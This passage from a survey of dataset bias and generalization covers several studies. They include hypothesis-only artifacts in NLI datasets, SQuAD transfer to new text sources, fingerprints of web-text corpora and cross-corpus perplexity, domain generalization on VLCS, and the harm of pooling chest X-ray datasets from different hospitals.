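Much of this research uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral. The online workers who wrote the hypotheses for the SNLI dataset received these examples.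 SNLI has 570,000 pairs, and its premises are captions of Flickr photographs. MultiNLI, made in nearly the same way, has 433,000 pairs from ten kinds of written and spoken English.

### Guessing from the hypothesis alone

The crowd workers who helped build SNLI and MultiNLI wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suspected that the workers had fallen into habits. They trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without the premises, and it chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs and about 53% of MultiNLI's. Always choosing the most common label would be right for 34% to 35% of pairs.

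Classifying a sentence pair from only one of its sentences is like classifying a photograph from a corner square, but the result is easier to interpret. The corner may contain real evidence about the object, while a sentence almost never determines whether it follows from another sentence that the classifier hasn't seen.

Words such as "nobody" and "never" signaled a contradiction, as did "cat", probably because so many captions describe dogs. General words such as "animal" and "outdoors" signaled entailment, perhaps because workers copied the example in their instructions. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer and to add a reason or purpose. Similar patterns appear beyond these two collections. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019), in six of ten inference datasets, classifiers given only the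 hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether classifiers that see both sentences use these cues. They split the test pairs into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading networks scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on its hard ones, and they concluded that the networks relied heavily on the cues. The 20.7-point difference probably overstates that reliance, because the hypothesis-only classifier guesses from typical wording and is less likely to match a wrong label, so the hard set will contain a larger share of mislabelled pairs.

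### Training on one inference collection and testing on others

In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) trained six networks on SNLI or MultiNLI and tested them on both datasets and on a smaller one, SICK. The table gives accuracy in percent for ESIM, a typical network of the time, and for BERT, which was first trained on a large amount of unlabelled text.

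| Trained on → tested on | ESIM | BERT | BERT's headline drop | BERT's transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → SNLI | 88.0 | 90.4 | | |
| MultiNLI → MultiNLI | 76.8 | 84.0 | | |
| SNLI → MultiNLI | 59.2 | 75.5 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| MultiNLI → SNLI | 66.4 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| SNLI → SICK | 54.3 | 56.9 | 33.5 | no native classifier |
| MultiNLI → SICK | 47.9 | 55.0 | 29.0 | no native classifier |

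The transfer gaps between MultiNLI and SNLI don't support Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's conclusion that training on several kinds of writing helps. They based it on the fact that accuracy falls less from MultiNLI to SNLI than in the other direction, but the drops differ because MultiNLI is a harder test. The transfer gap instead compares two networks on the same test, one trained on that test's own dataset and one trained on the other dataset. For all six networks, this gap is larger when the MultiNLI-trained network is tested on SNLI. For BERT, the gap is about 18% in both directions when measured as a share of the first network's lead over always guessing the most common label.

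BERT's gaps are about half the size of ESIM's, so learning from unlabelled text helped a good deal. But transfer between SNLI and MultiNLI is a weak test of reliance on quirks. The two datasets were built in nearly the same way, and negation is a sign of contradiction in both, so a network that relies on negation will lose little accuracy when tested on the other dataset.

### What counts as a contradiction

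The much larger drops on SICK come partly from a different rule for labelling contradictions. In one SICK pair, one sentence describes a young child running over fallen leaves and the other describes a young child lying on a gravel road covered with dead leaves. BERT, trained on SNLI, classified the pair as a contradiction, but SICK's label is neutral. SNLI's workers wrote about a single photograph, so both sentences would describe the same child, who can't be running and lying down at once. Under SICK's stricter rule, both sentences can be true because they may describe different children.

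This is a mismatch in labeling rules. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis print ten randomly chosen BERT errors on SICK, and in at least four of them BERT predicted contradiction where the SICK label is neutral. Ten errors are too few to estimate how much of the drop this mismatch explains. The SICK labels also seem inconsistent with their own rule. A woman taking off a cloak and a woman putting one on are labeled a contradiction, although these could be two women as easily as the leaves could involve two children.

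A fairer test would merge "neutral" and "contradiction" into "does not follow" in both training and testing, since the datasets differ mainly in how they separate those two labels. A classifier trained on SICK itself would also help, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis considered its roughly 10,000 pairs too few for training.

### Newer language models

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, dropped all neutral pairs to handle differing rules, leaving two labels and a chance score of 50%. They fine-tuned language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI and tested them on seven other datasets. These models are much weaker than the best 2026 models. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on SNLI.

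| Tested on | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MultiNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS (misleading paraphrases) | 49.7 | 69.6 |

On MultiNLI, both models score within about three points of the same model trained on MultiNLI, a gap too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs. The other collections have no comparable score from a model trained on the same collection. The two models do well on different collections, so testing on only one would give a misleading ranking.

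Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether doing well on one outside dataset predicts doing well on another. They saved copies of each model during training, predicted each copy's outside scores from its score on its own dataset, and checked whether the prediction errors on two outside datasets were correlated. They found no consistent pattern, and errors on the same two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. Part of this inconsistency may be noise, because when a model scores close to chance on a dataset, as OPT does on PAWS, changes in its score between copies mean very little.

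Other recent results vary as much:

- *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (2025) tested language models on identifying facts about people in text, such as how two people are related. Scores almost always fell when the training and test collections differed. Training on a collection called NYT gave worse results on another, TACRED-RE, than no training at all, which the paper attributes to errors in NYT's labels.
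- *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) fine-tuned a model on three parts of a four-part inference collection. On the fourth part it beat GPT-4 and Claude 3, which had seen a few examples from all four. The parts belong to one project and probably share labelling rules, which makes this an easier move than most.
- *Adversarial NLI* (2019) is older but has the most striking transfer. Its writers composed hypotheses to fool existing models. A network called RoBERTa, trained on those 163,000 pairs alone, scored about 86% on MultiNLI, as high as BERT trained on 943,000 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. RoBERTa is the stronger network, so a native RoBERTa would probably have done better still.

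As models improve, disagreement over labels accounts for more of their remaining errors. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 MultiNLI pairs that the largest Llama 3.1 model got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. For one pair, 31 of 100 people had chosen the same answer as the model. A model trained on MultiNLI could score higher by learning which defensible answer the dataset's annotators preferred, much as image classifiers learn which of several objects in a picture is the ImageNet label.

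### Question answering with only the text changed

The best-controlled test on text uses SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, which a program answers by selecting words from the paragraph. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated the original data-collection procedure with the same instructions, interface and pay. They made four new test sets, one each from Wikipedia, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, and ran more than 100 existing models on them. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in the closest human answer.

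Scores on the new Wikipedia set differed from those on the old test set by only 1.5 points on average, so years of competition on the old set had not noticeably inflated scores there. Average scores fell by 3.8 points on text from the New York Times, 14.0 on text from Reddit and 17.4 on text from Amazon.

Some of the researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set. Comparing the Amazon set with the new Wikipedia set removes any effect of the rebuilding.

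| | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon | Drop from new Wikipedia to Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 | 0.3 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 | 6.5 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 | 10.0 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 | 20.3 |

People found the Amazon questions no harder, so badly worded questions or unreliable answers can't explain the drop. The annotation procedure was also the same, so a difference in labeling rules is an unlikely explanation. As with ImageNet-V2, the models' scores on the old and new tests lay close to a line, and better models' scores dropped less.

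Miller and colleagues could not find out what makes Reddit and Amazon difficult for models. They compared the types of answer, the grammar of the questions and the reasoning required, but none of these explained much. In a later thesis, *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2022), Miller estimated that the change in answer types would lead to a loss of 2 to 3 points on Reddit for a smaller group of models, which actually lost 12.6. Miller also found smaller drops on questions where all the annotators gave the same answer. Nobody in these studies trained a model on Reddit or Amazon questions, so the transfer gap is unknown.

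### Telling web corpora apart

Language models first learn by predicting the next word in very large collections of text, or corpora. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) tested dataset classification on seven of these corpora. All seven come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but their makers used different programs to extract the text, remove duplicates and filter out low-quality pages.

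A small language model, fine-tuned on 160 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from each corpus, identified whether texts came from C4, FineWeb or RefinedWeb with 74.8% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%. Two machine learning researchers, who classified 100 texts each, averaged 63% at distinguishing C4 from FineWeb, compared with 88% for the model. Like the volunteers who sorted images, they had seen far fewer examples than the model.

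Mansour and Heckel then altered the texts from C4 and FineWeb and trained a new classifier each time. GPT-4o mini did the rewriting.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4 |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, keeping the format | 83.2 |
| Rewritten, with no instruction about format | 79.5 |
| Rewritten, avoiding line breaks, lists and other formatting | 66.0 |
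| Original words, with line breaks and list markers removed | 72.4 |
| Word counts only | 63.5 |

Formatting is evidently a strong cue, since removing it while keeping the original words lowers accuracy by 15 points. The rest of the signal must come from wording and content, and the 66.0% accuracy on text rewritten without formatting suggests that content alone carries some information. Broad subject matter probably isn't the main source of that information, because C4 and FineWeb have similar proportions of 13 themes such as science and advertising.

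The date of the web pages seems to be a weak cue for telling corpora apart. C4 comes from April 2019 and DolmaCC from 2020 to 2023, yet these two were the hardest of all 21 pairs to separate, at 69.4% accuracy. DCLM-Baseline, whose extraction program often puts a blank line between sentences, was the easiest corpus to recognise, with accuracy of 97% or more against any other.

### Perplexity across corpora

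To see whether these differences affect transfer, Mansour and Heckel trained a small language model on each corpus and measured its perplexity on the others. Before each token, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂, …, p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/30 has a perplexity of 30, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The table shows five of the corpora and Paloma, a benchmark that includes tweets, computer code and academic writing.

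| Trained on | C4 | FineWeb | RefinedWeb | DCLM-Baseline | FineWeb-Edu | Paloma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | **30.5** | 39.2 | 46.1 | 54.8 | 31.4 | 55.9 |
| FineWeb | 34.2 | **34.4** | 38.9 | 53.1 | 28.9 | 54.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 34.2 | 35.2 | **35.1** | 45.4 | 29.5 | 47.6 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 41.2 | 41.4 | 46.2 | **32.3** | 28.9 | 42.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 43.5 | 45.1 | 51.9 | 57.2 | **23.7** | 66.3 |

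On every corpus, the model trained on that corpus does best. Some text is also easier to predict. The FineWeb model does better on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of FineWeb's educational pages, than on FineWeb, but it still does worse there than the model trained on FineWeb-Edu.

How accurately a classifier separates two datasets doesn't predict the size of these gaps. A classifier separates DCLM-Baseline from FineWeb-Edu with 98.5% accuracy, but the DCLM model's perplexity on FineWeb-Edu is 22% above the native model's, while the FineWeb-Edu model's perplexity on DCLM-Baseline is 77% above the native model's.

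A higher perplexity means that the model gives lower probability to that kind of text, not necessarily that it will answer questions about the text less well. Perplexity counts a line break like any other token, so part of the gap on DCLM-Baseline may come from the low probability the model gives to its blank lines. Recalculating the table with formatting removed would show how much of the gap is due to formatting.

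Mansour and Heckel note that lower perplexity often goes with better performance on practical tasks, but FineWeb-Edu fits this pattern poorly. The model trained on it has the highest perplexity on all six other corpora, yet they report that larger models trained on it do very well on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The comparison is loose because those larger models are not the ones in the table. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) similarly found that a model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) on one body of text predicts its loss on other tests along a regular curve, and that the choice of training data affects the curve more than anything else. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable guide to progress among models trained on the same data, but a poor way to rank models trained on different corpora.

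### Text generated by trained models

Language models also reproduce the quirks of their training corpora. Mansour and Heckel took three public models, each trained on only one of RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, and generated text from each starting with a single token. A classifier trained on the original corpora identified the correct corpus for 89.15% of the generated texts, almost the same as its 89.76% on original texts. The classifier had never trained on generated text, so it must have relied on features of the corpora rather than features of the particular models.

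The effect was weaker but still present in models trained further to follow instructions. With two corpora, classifiers were 97.4% accurate on text from the original models and 89.1% accurate on text from the versions trained to follow instructions.

This is stronger evidence than dataset classification alone, because it shows that the models learned the quirks. But these models are trained to imitate their training text, and a model that puts blank lines between its sentences may answer questions just as well. To show harm, one would have to change the formatting of a question and find that the model's answer changed.

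The same method gives outsiders some information about undisclosed training data. Mansour and Heckel classified text generated by a model trained on seven known sources and estimated roughly the right share of the training data for most of them. The estimates were less accurate for C4 and general Common Crawl text, which overlap.

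## Training on several collections at once

Training on several collections can improve a classifier's transfer to new data and also help test why it transferred poorly. If a car classifier fails on new pictures because it relies on side views, adding collections with front and rear views should help, because side views would no longer be enough to recognise most of the training cars. Adding these collections would not make half-hidden cars easier to recognise, or teach the classifier a labelling rule that none of the training collections follows.

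Pooling collections also adds pictures, which can raise accuracy on a new collection whatever caused the drop there. A better test compares two methods trained on the same pooled pictures, where only one method looks for what the collections have in common. If that method does better on a new collection, the other was probably relying on something specific to its training collections. If it does no better, the result is harder to interpret, because the method may not have found what the collections have in common, the training collections may share a quirk, or the drop in accuracy may have nothing to do with quirks.

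### A common part and a correction for each collection

Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, built such a method on linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of a picture by a weight and answer "car" if the total is positive. They gave each collection i its own weights, made of two parts:

w_i = w_vw + Δ_i

The common part, w_vw (for "visual world"), is the same for every collection, and Δ_i is a correction for collection i. On a new collection, they use w_vw alone. Write x for a picture's features and y for its label, 1 with a car and −1 without. Training looks for the weights that minimise

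½‖w_vw‖² + (λ/2) Σ‖Δ_i‖² + C₁ Σ max(0, 1 − y w_vw·x) + C₂ Σ max(0, 1 − y (w_vw + Δ_i)·x)

The first two terms keep the common weights and the corrections small. The third penalizes errors from the common weights on pictures from all the collections, and the fourth penalizes errors from each collection's full weights on its own pictures. If the common weights give a Caltech101 car a total of 0.4, the third term adds a penalty of 0.6 times C₁. If the Caltech101 correction adds 0.6 for wheels seen from the side, the car's total rises to 1 and the fourth term adds no penalty for it.

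The setting λ controls how much the method differs from plain pooling. If λ is very large, the corrections shrink to zero and w_vw is an ordinary support vector machine (SVM) trained on the pooled pictures. If λ is zero, w_vw is also an ordinary pooled SVM, because the corrections can minimize the fourth term whatever w_vw is. Between these extremes, the penalty on the corrections pulls w_vw towards the average of the collections' own weights, in which each collection counts equally however many pictures it has.

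Khosla and colleagues used PASCAL VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09, with five classes: bird, car, chair, dog and person. Except in the first column, the table gives average precision (AP) for cars when the training data included all four collections.

| Tested on | Native SVM | Pooled SVM | Common weights | Common weights plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL | 65.0 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 63.8 |
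| LabelMe | 73.1 | 72.2 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Caltech101 | 99.5 | 93.6 | 97.9 | 99.8 |
| SUN09 | 59.7 | 54.9 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Average | 74.3 | 69.9 | 70.9 | 74.2 |

The pooled SVM does worse than the SVMs trained and tested on a single collection, even though it trained on all of their pictures, so unfamiliar pictures can't explain the loss. Evidently, one set of weights on these simple features could not fit all four collections. The common weights recover one point on average, with the largest gain on Caltech101 and a loss on PASCAL. Part of that gain may come from giving smaller collections more influence rather than from removing quirks.

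The more important test held out each collection in turn and trained on the other three. The common weights beat the pooled SVM by an average of 2.8 points in classification and 0.7 in detection. These gains support the idea that the pooled SVM relied partly on dataset quirks. Khosla and colleagues published only the gains for this test, not the scores, so it is unknown what share of the transfer gap the method closed.

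The corrections provide further evidence. When Khosla and colleagues ranked PASCAL pictures with each collection's full weights, Caltech101's weights favoured side views of cars, SUN09's favoured front and rear views, and LabelMe's favoured views at about 45 degrees. The corrections could also be used to pick out car pictures from their own collection, with AP between 37 and 73, where chance is 25. They had been trained only to help recognise cars, not to tell collections apart, so this is evidence that car classifiers use cues that distinguish the collections. The result for people was less clear, since LabelMe's correction was slightly better than SUN09's own at picking out pictures of people from SUN09.

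### The same method with deep features

Tommasi and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2015 on cars, cows, dogs and chairs, with up to six collections. The method usually beat plain pooling with bag-of-words features but usually lost to it with DeCAF features. For cows, both approaches scored below a native classifier.

Tommasi and colleagues suggest that the collections have less in common when the features are more detailed. 4,096 detailed features may also let one set of weights fit every collection, in which case the corrections would make little difference. The failure doesn't rule out quirks as a cause of the remaining gap, because the method can remove only quirks that a fixed addition to the weights can express.

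A different remedy did work with deep features. Tommasi and colleagues trained a classifier for 40 classes on pictures from the Bing search engine and applied it to unlabelled pictures from Caltech-256 or SUN. They added the pictures it classified most confidently to the training set, labelled with its own answers, and repeated this ten times. Accuracy rose consistently, especially when the classifier had started with few Bing pictures per class. The added labels still followed Bing's version of each class, so the method could not have corrected a label-rule mismatch. The gain must come from training on pictures that resemble the test pictures, which suggests that covariate shift caused part of the loss.

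### VLCS

The four collections that Khosla and colleagues used became a standard benchmark in 2013, when Fang, Xu and Rockmore published VLCS, named after VOC, LabelMe, Caltech and SUN. VLCS has 10,729 pictures, each labeled with one of the same five classes. It keeps the old comparison between Caltech101 and PASCAL in use. Researchers usually train on three of the collections and test on the fourth, a task known as domain generalization.

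The classes vary widely in size. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists 1,264 pictures of people in SUN09 but only 20 of birds. A program that always answered "person" would be right for 61.5% of the Caltech101 pictures and 38.5% of the SUN09 pictures.

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for learning what training collections share. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with ordinary training, which minimises errors on the pooled pictures. The study trained 45,900 networks on seven benchmarks, including VLCS, and gave every method the same network architectures and the same number of attempts to find good settings. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point of accuracy on average across the benchmarks.

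Ordinary training also beat the best previously published average for VLCS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, more varied alterations of the training pictures and careful tuning. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last row comes from *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), which lists scores for many of the same methods as baselines for its own method. Of the methods it lists, CORAL scores best on VLCS. CORAL pushes a network towards features with the same averages and correlations in every training collection.

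| Method | Caltech101 | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC 2007 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "person" | 61.5 | 46.6 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 47.7 |
| Best earlier method (2019) | 95.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 71.1 | 75.9 |
| Ordinary training (2020) | 97.6 | 63.3 | 72.2 | 76.4 | 77.4 |
| CORAL (reported in 2022) | 98.3 | 66.1 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 78.8 |

Accuracy varies far more between test collections than between methods. An ordinary network trained without any Caltech101 pictures still classifies 97.6% of them correctly, so a network trained on Caltech101 itself could be at most 2.4 points better. The same kind of network gets only about 63% right on LabelMe.

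How researchers choose a method's settings matters as much as the method. Someone who tunes on the test collection has in effect used its labels. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed this, ordinary training's average accuracy across the seven benchmarks rose from 67.0% to 68.9%, a larger gain than any specialised method had achieved. A small published gain on VLCS is therefore weak evidence that a method has stopped a classifier relying on dataset quirks.

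### Starting from a web-trained model

Recent methods start from CLIP or a similar model. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested how much of these methods' success comes from that starting point. A network trained from scratch on three of the VLCS collections averaged 55.2% on the fourth, only 7.5 points better than always answering "person". The next table gives average accuracy for a version of CLIP trained on LAION. The last two columns leave out pictures that CLIP's features place very far from their label, many of which are mislabelled. The remaining pictures are split between those columns by how well CLIP matches picture and label.

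| Training on VLCS | All pictures | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 95.9 | 80.2 |
| Ordinary, on the other three collections | 77.9 | 85.3 | 76.4 |
| CLIPood, on the other three collections | 83.4 | 92.5 | 80.7 |
| Ordinary, on all four collections | 87.9 | 93.8 | 92.4 |

After ordinary training on three collections, CLIP scored 4.5 points lower on the fourth than it did with no further training. CLIP may have picked up the quirks or labelling rules of the three, but training on any small set of pictures can also make a network lose useful features, and Teterwak and colleagues favour that explanation. CLIPood, the best specialised method in the comparison, keeps the network close to its original state and scores just one point above the original CLIP. Its lead over ordinary training comes mostly from avoiding that drop, so it is weak evidence about quirks.

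Adding pictures from the fourth collection raises the accuracy of ordinary training from 77.9% to 87.9%. That ten-point difference approximates a transfer gap, but it also includes any gain from learning the fourth collection's labelling habits. Teterwak and colleagues found exact copies of some benchmark pictures in LAION, so some of CLIP's success may come from training on the test pictures.

### How the labels limit VLCS scores

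Even the network trained on all four collections got 12.1% of the pictures wrong. Many of these errors probably come from the labels. Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025) found in *Noise-Aware Generalization* that Caltech101's labels are fairly clean, while LabelMe's and SUN09's are much noisier. The main problem is again pictures with several objects, such as one labelled "person" that also shows a car or chair. This fits the scores by collection, which are near 98% on Caltech101 and lowest on LabelMe. No method can learn from three collections which object will be labelled in the fourth, unless the labelled object is chosen in the same way in all four.

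Teterwak and colleagues' filter discarded 12.41% of VLCS as probably mislabelled. The network trained on all four collections misclassified only 6% to 8% of the remaining pictures. However, the filter uses CLIP to detect wrong labels, so it also removes correctly labelled pictures that CLIP matches poorly to their labels. These probably include pictures of small objects. In SUN09, the cars that CLIP matched poorly often stood in front of historic buildings and took up little of the picture.

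Wrong training labels seem to do less harm than wrong test labels. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that adding wrong labels to VLCS's training pictures left accuracy about the same. But the added errors may be more random than the real ones, and a network can learn systematic errors, such as always naming the person in a picture.

Wang and colleagues tried to correct the training labels by comparing collections. Within one collection, a mislabelled picture may resemble its wrong class because of a shared background. They therefore compared each suspicious picture with the typical features of each class in the other collections, and gave it the label of the closest match. Combined with an improved form of ordinary training, this reached 89.0% accuracy on the held-out collection, compared with 86.6% without relabelling. Comparing pictures only within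 their own collection gave 87.6%. The 1.4-point advantage of comparing across collections is modest evidence that quirks had made some wrong labels harder to detect.

The 89.0% is among the highest recent averages for VLCS, but it isn't comparable with the older ones. With the same type of network, ordinary training scored 84.6% in Wang and colleagues' 2025 tests and 77.4% in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's. A comparison within the 2025 tests is safer. There, ordinary training scored 88.5% on new pictures from the three training collections, 3.9 points higher than on the held-out collection. Each collection takes a turn as the held-out one, so both averages cover the same four collections and differences in difficulty should roughly cancel. The 3.9 points are therefore an estimate of the transfer gap, and they are much smaller than the 11.5% error rate on familiar collections.

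### Adding a second hospital

Pooling datasets can make a classifier worse when the source predicts the label. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on chest X-rays from one hospital dataset, then added a second, and tested the networks from each stage on patients from both hospitals. They used four datasets and nine labels, which gave 108 combinations. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four accuracies for ill and healthy patients at each hospital.

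Adding the second dataset lowered this score in 47 of the 108 cases, or 43%, even though it made the training data more like the test data. With the number of training X-rays held fixed, the share rose to 51%. By contrast, Liu and He's network trained on combined datasets had the best average of any they trained, but its task had no labels that could be predicted from the data's source.

Compton and colleagues blame the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found, in which a network uses the hospital to predict the disease. If hospital A has the higher disease rate, this shortcut should raise accuracy for ill patients at A and healthy patients at B, and lower it for healthy patients at A and ill patients at B. This pattern appeared in 37 of the 47 cases. The shortcut explains most cases better than a lower overall disease rate in the pooled data, which could also cause harm by making the network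 answer "ill" less often at both hospitals. That would tend to lower accuracy for ill patients and raise it for healthy patients at both hospitals.

Extra data almost always helped with detecting an enlarged heart, which is relatively easy to see, but often hurt with pneumonia, which is harder. One would expect this if networks rely more on an image's source when the evidence in the lungs is weak.

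If the shortcut causes the harm, equalising the hospitals' disease rates should remove it. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with the lower rate. Balancing improved the score in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had hurt, and in 33 of those the model trained on the balanced pair also outscored the one trained on the single hospital. It lowered the score in 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had not hurt, probably because it threw away data.

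The improvement in 45 cases is weaker evidence for the shortcut than it seems, because discarding healthy patients also raises the overall disease rate, which increases the number of "ill" answers. A cleaner test would vary the difference in disease rate between the hospitals while keeping the overall rate fixed. Zech and colleagues did this with an overall rate of 5%, and their networks still learned to use the hospital.
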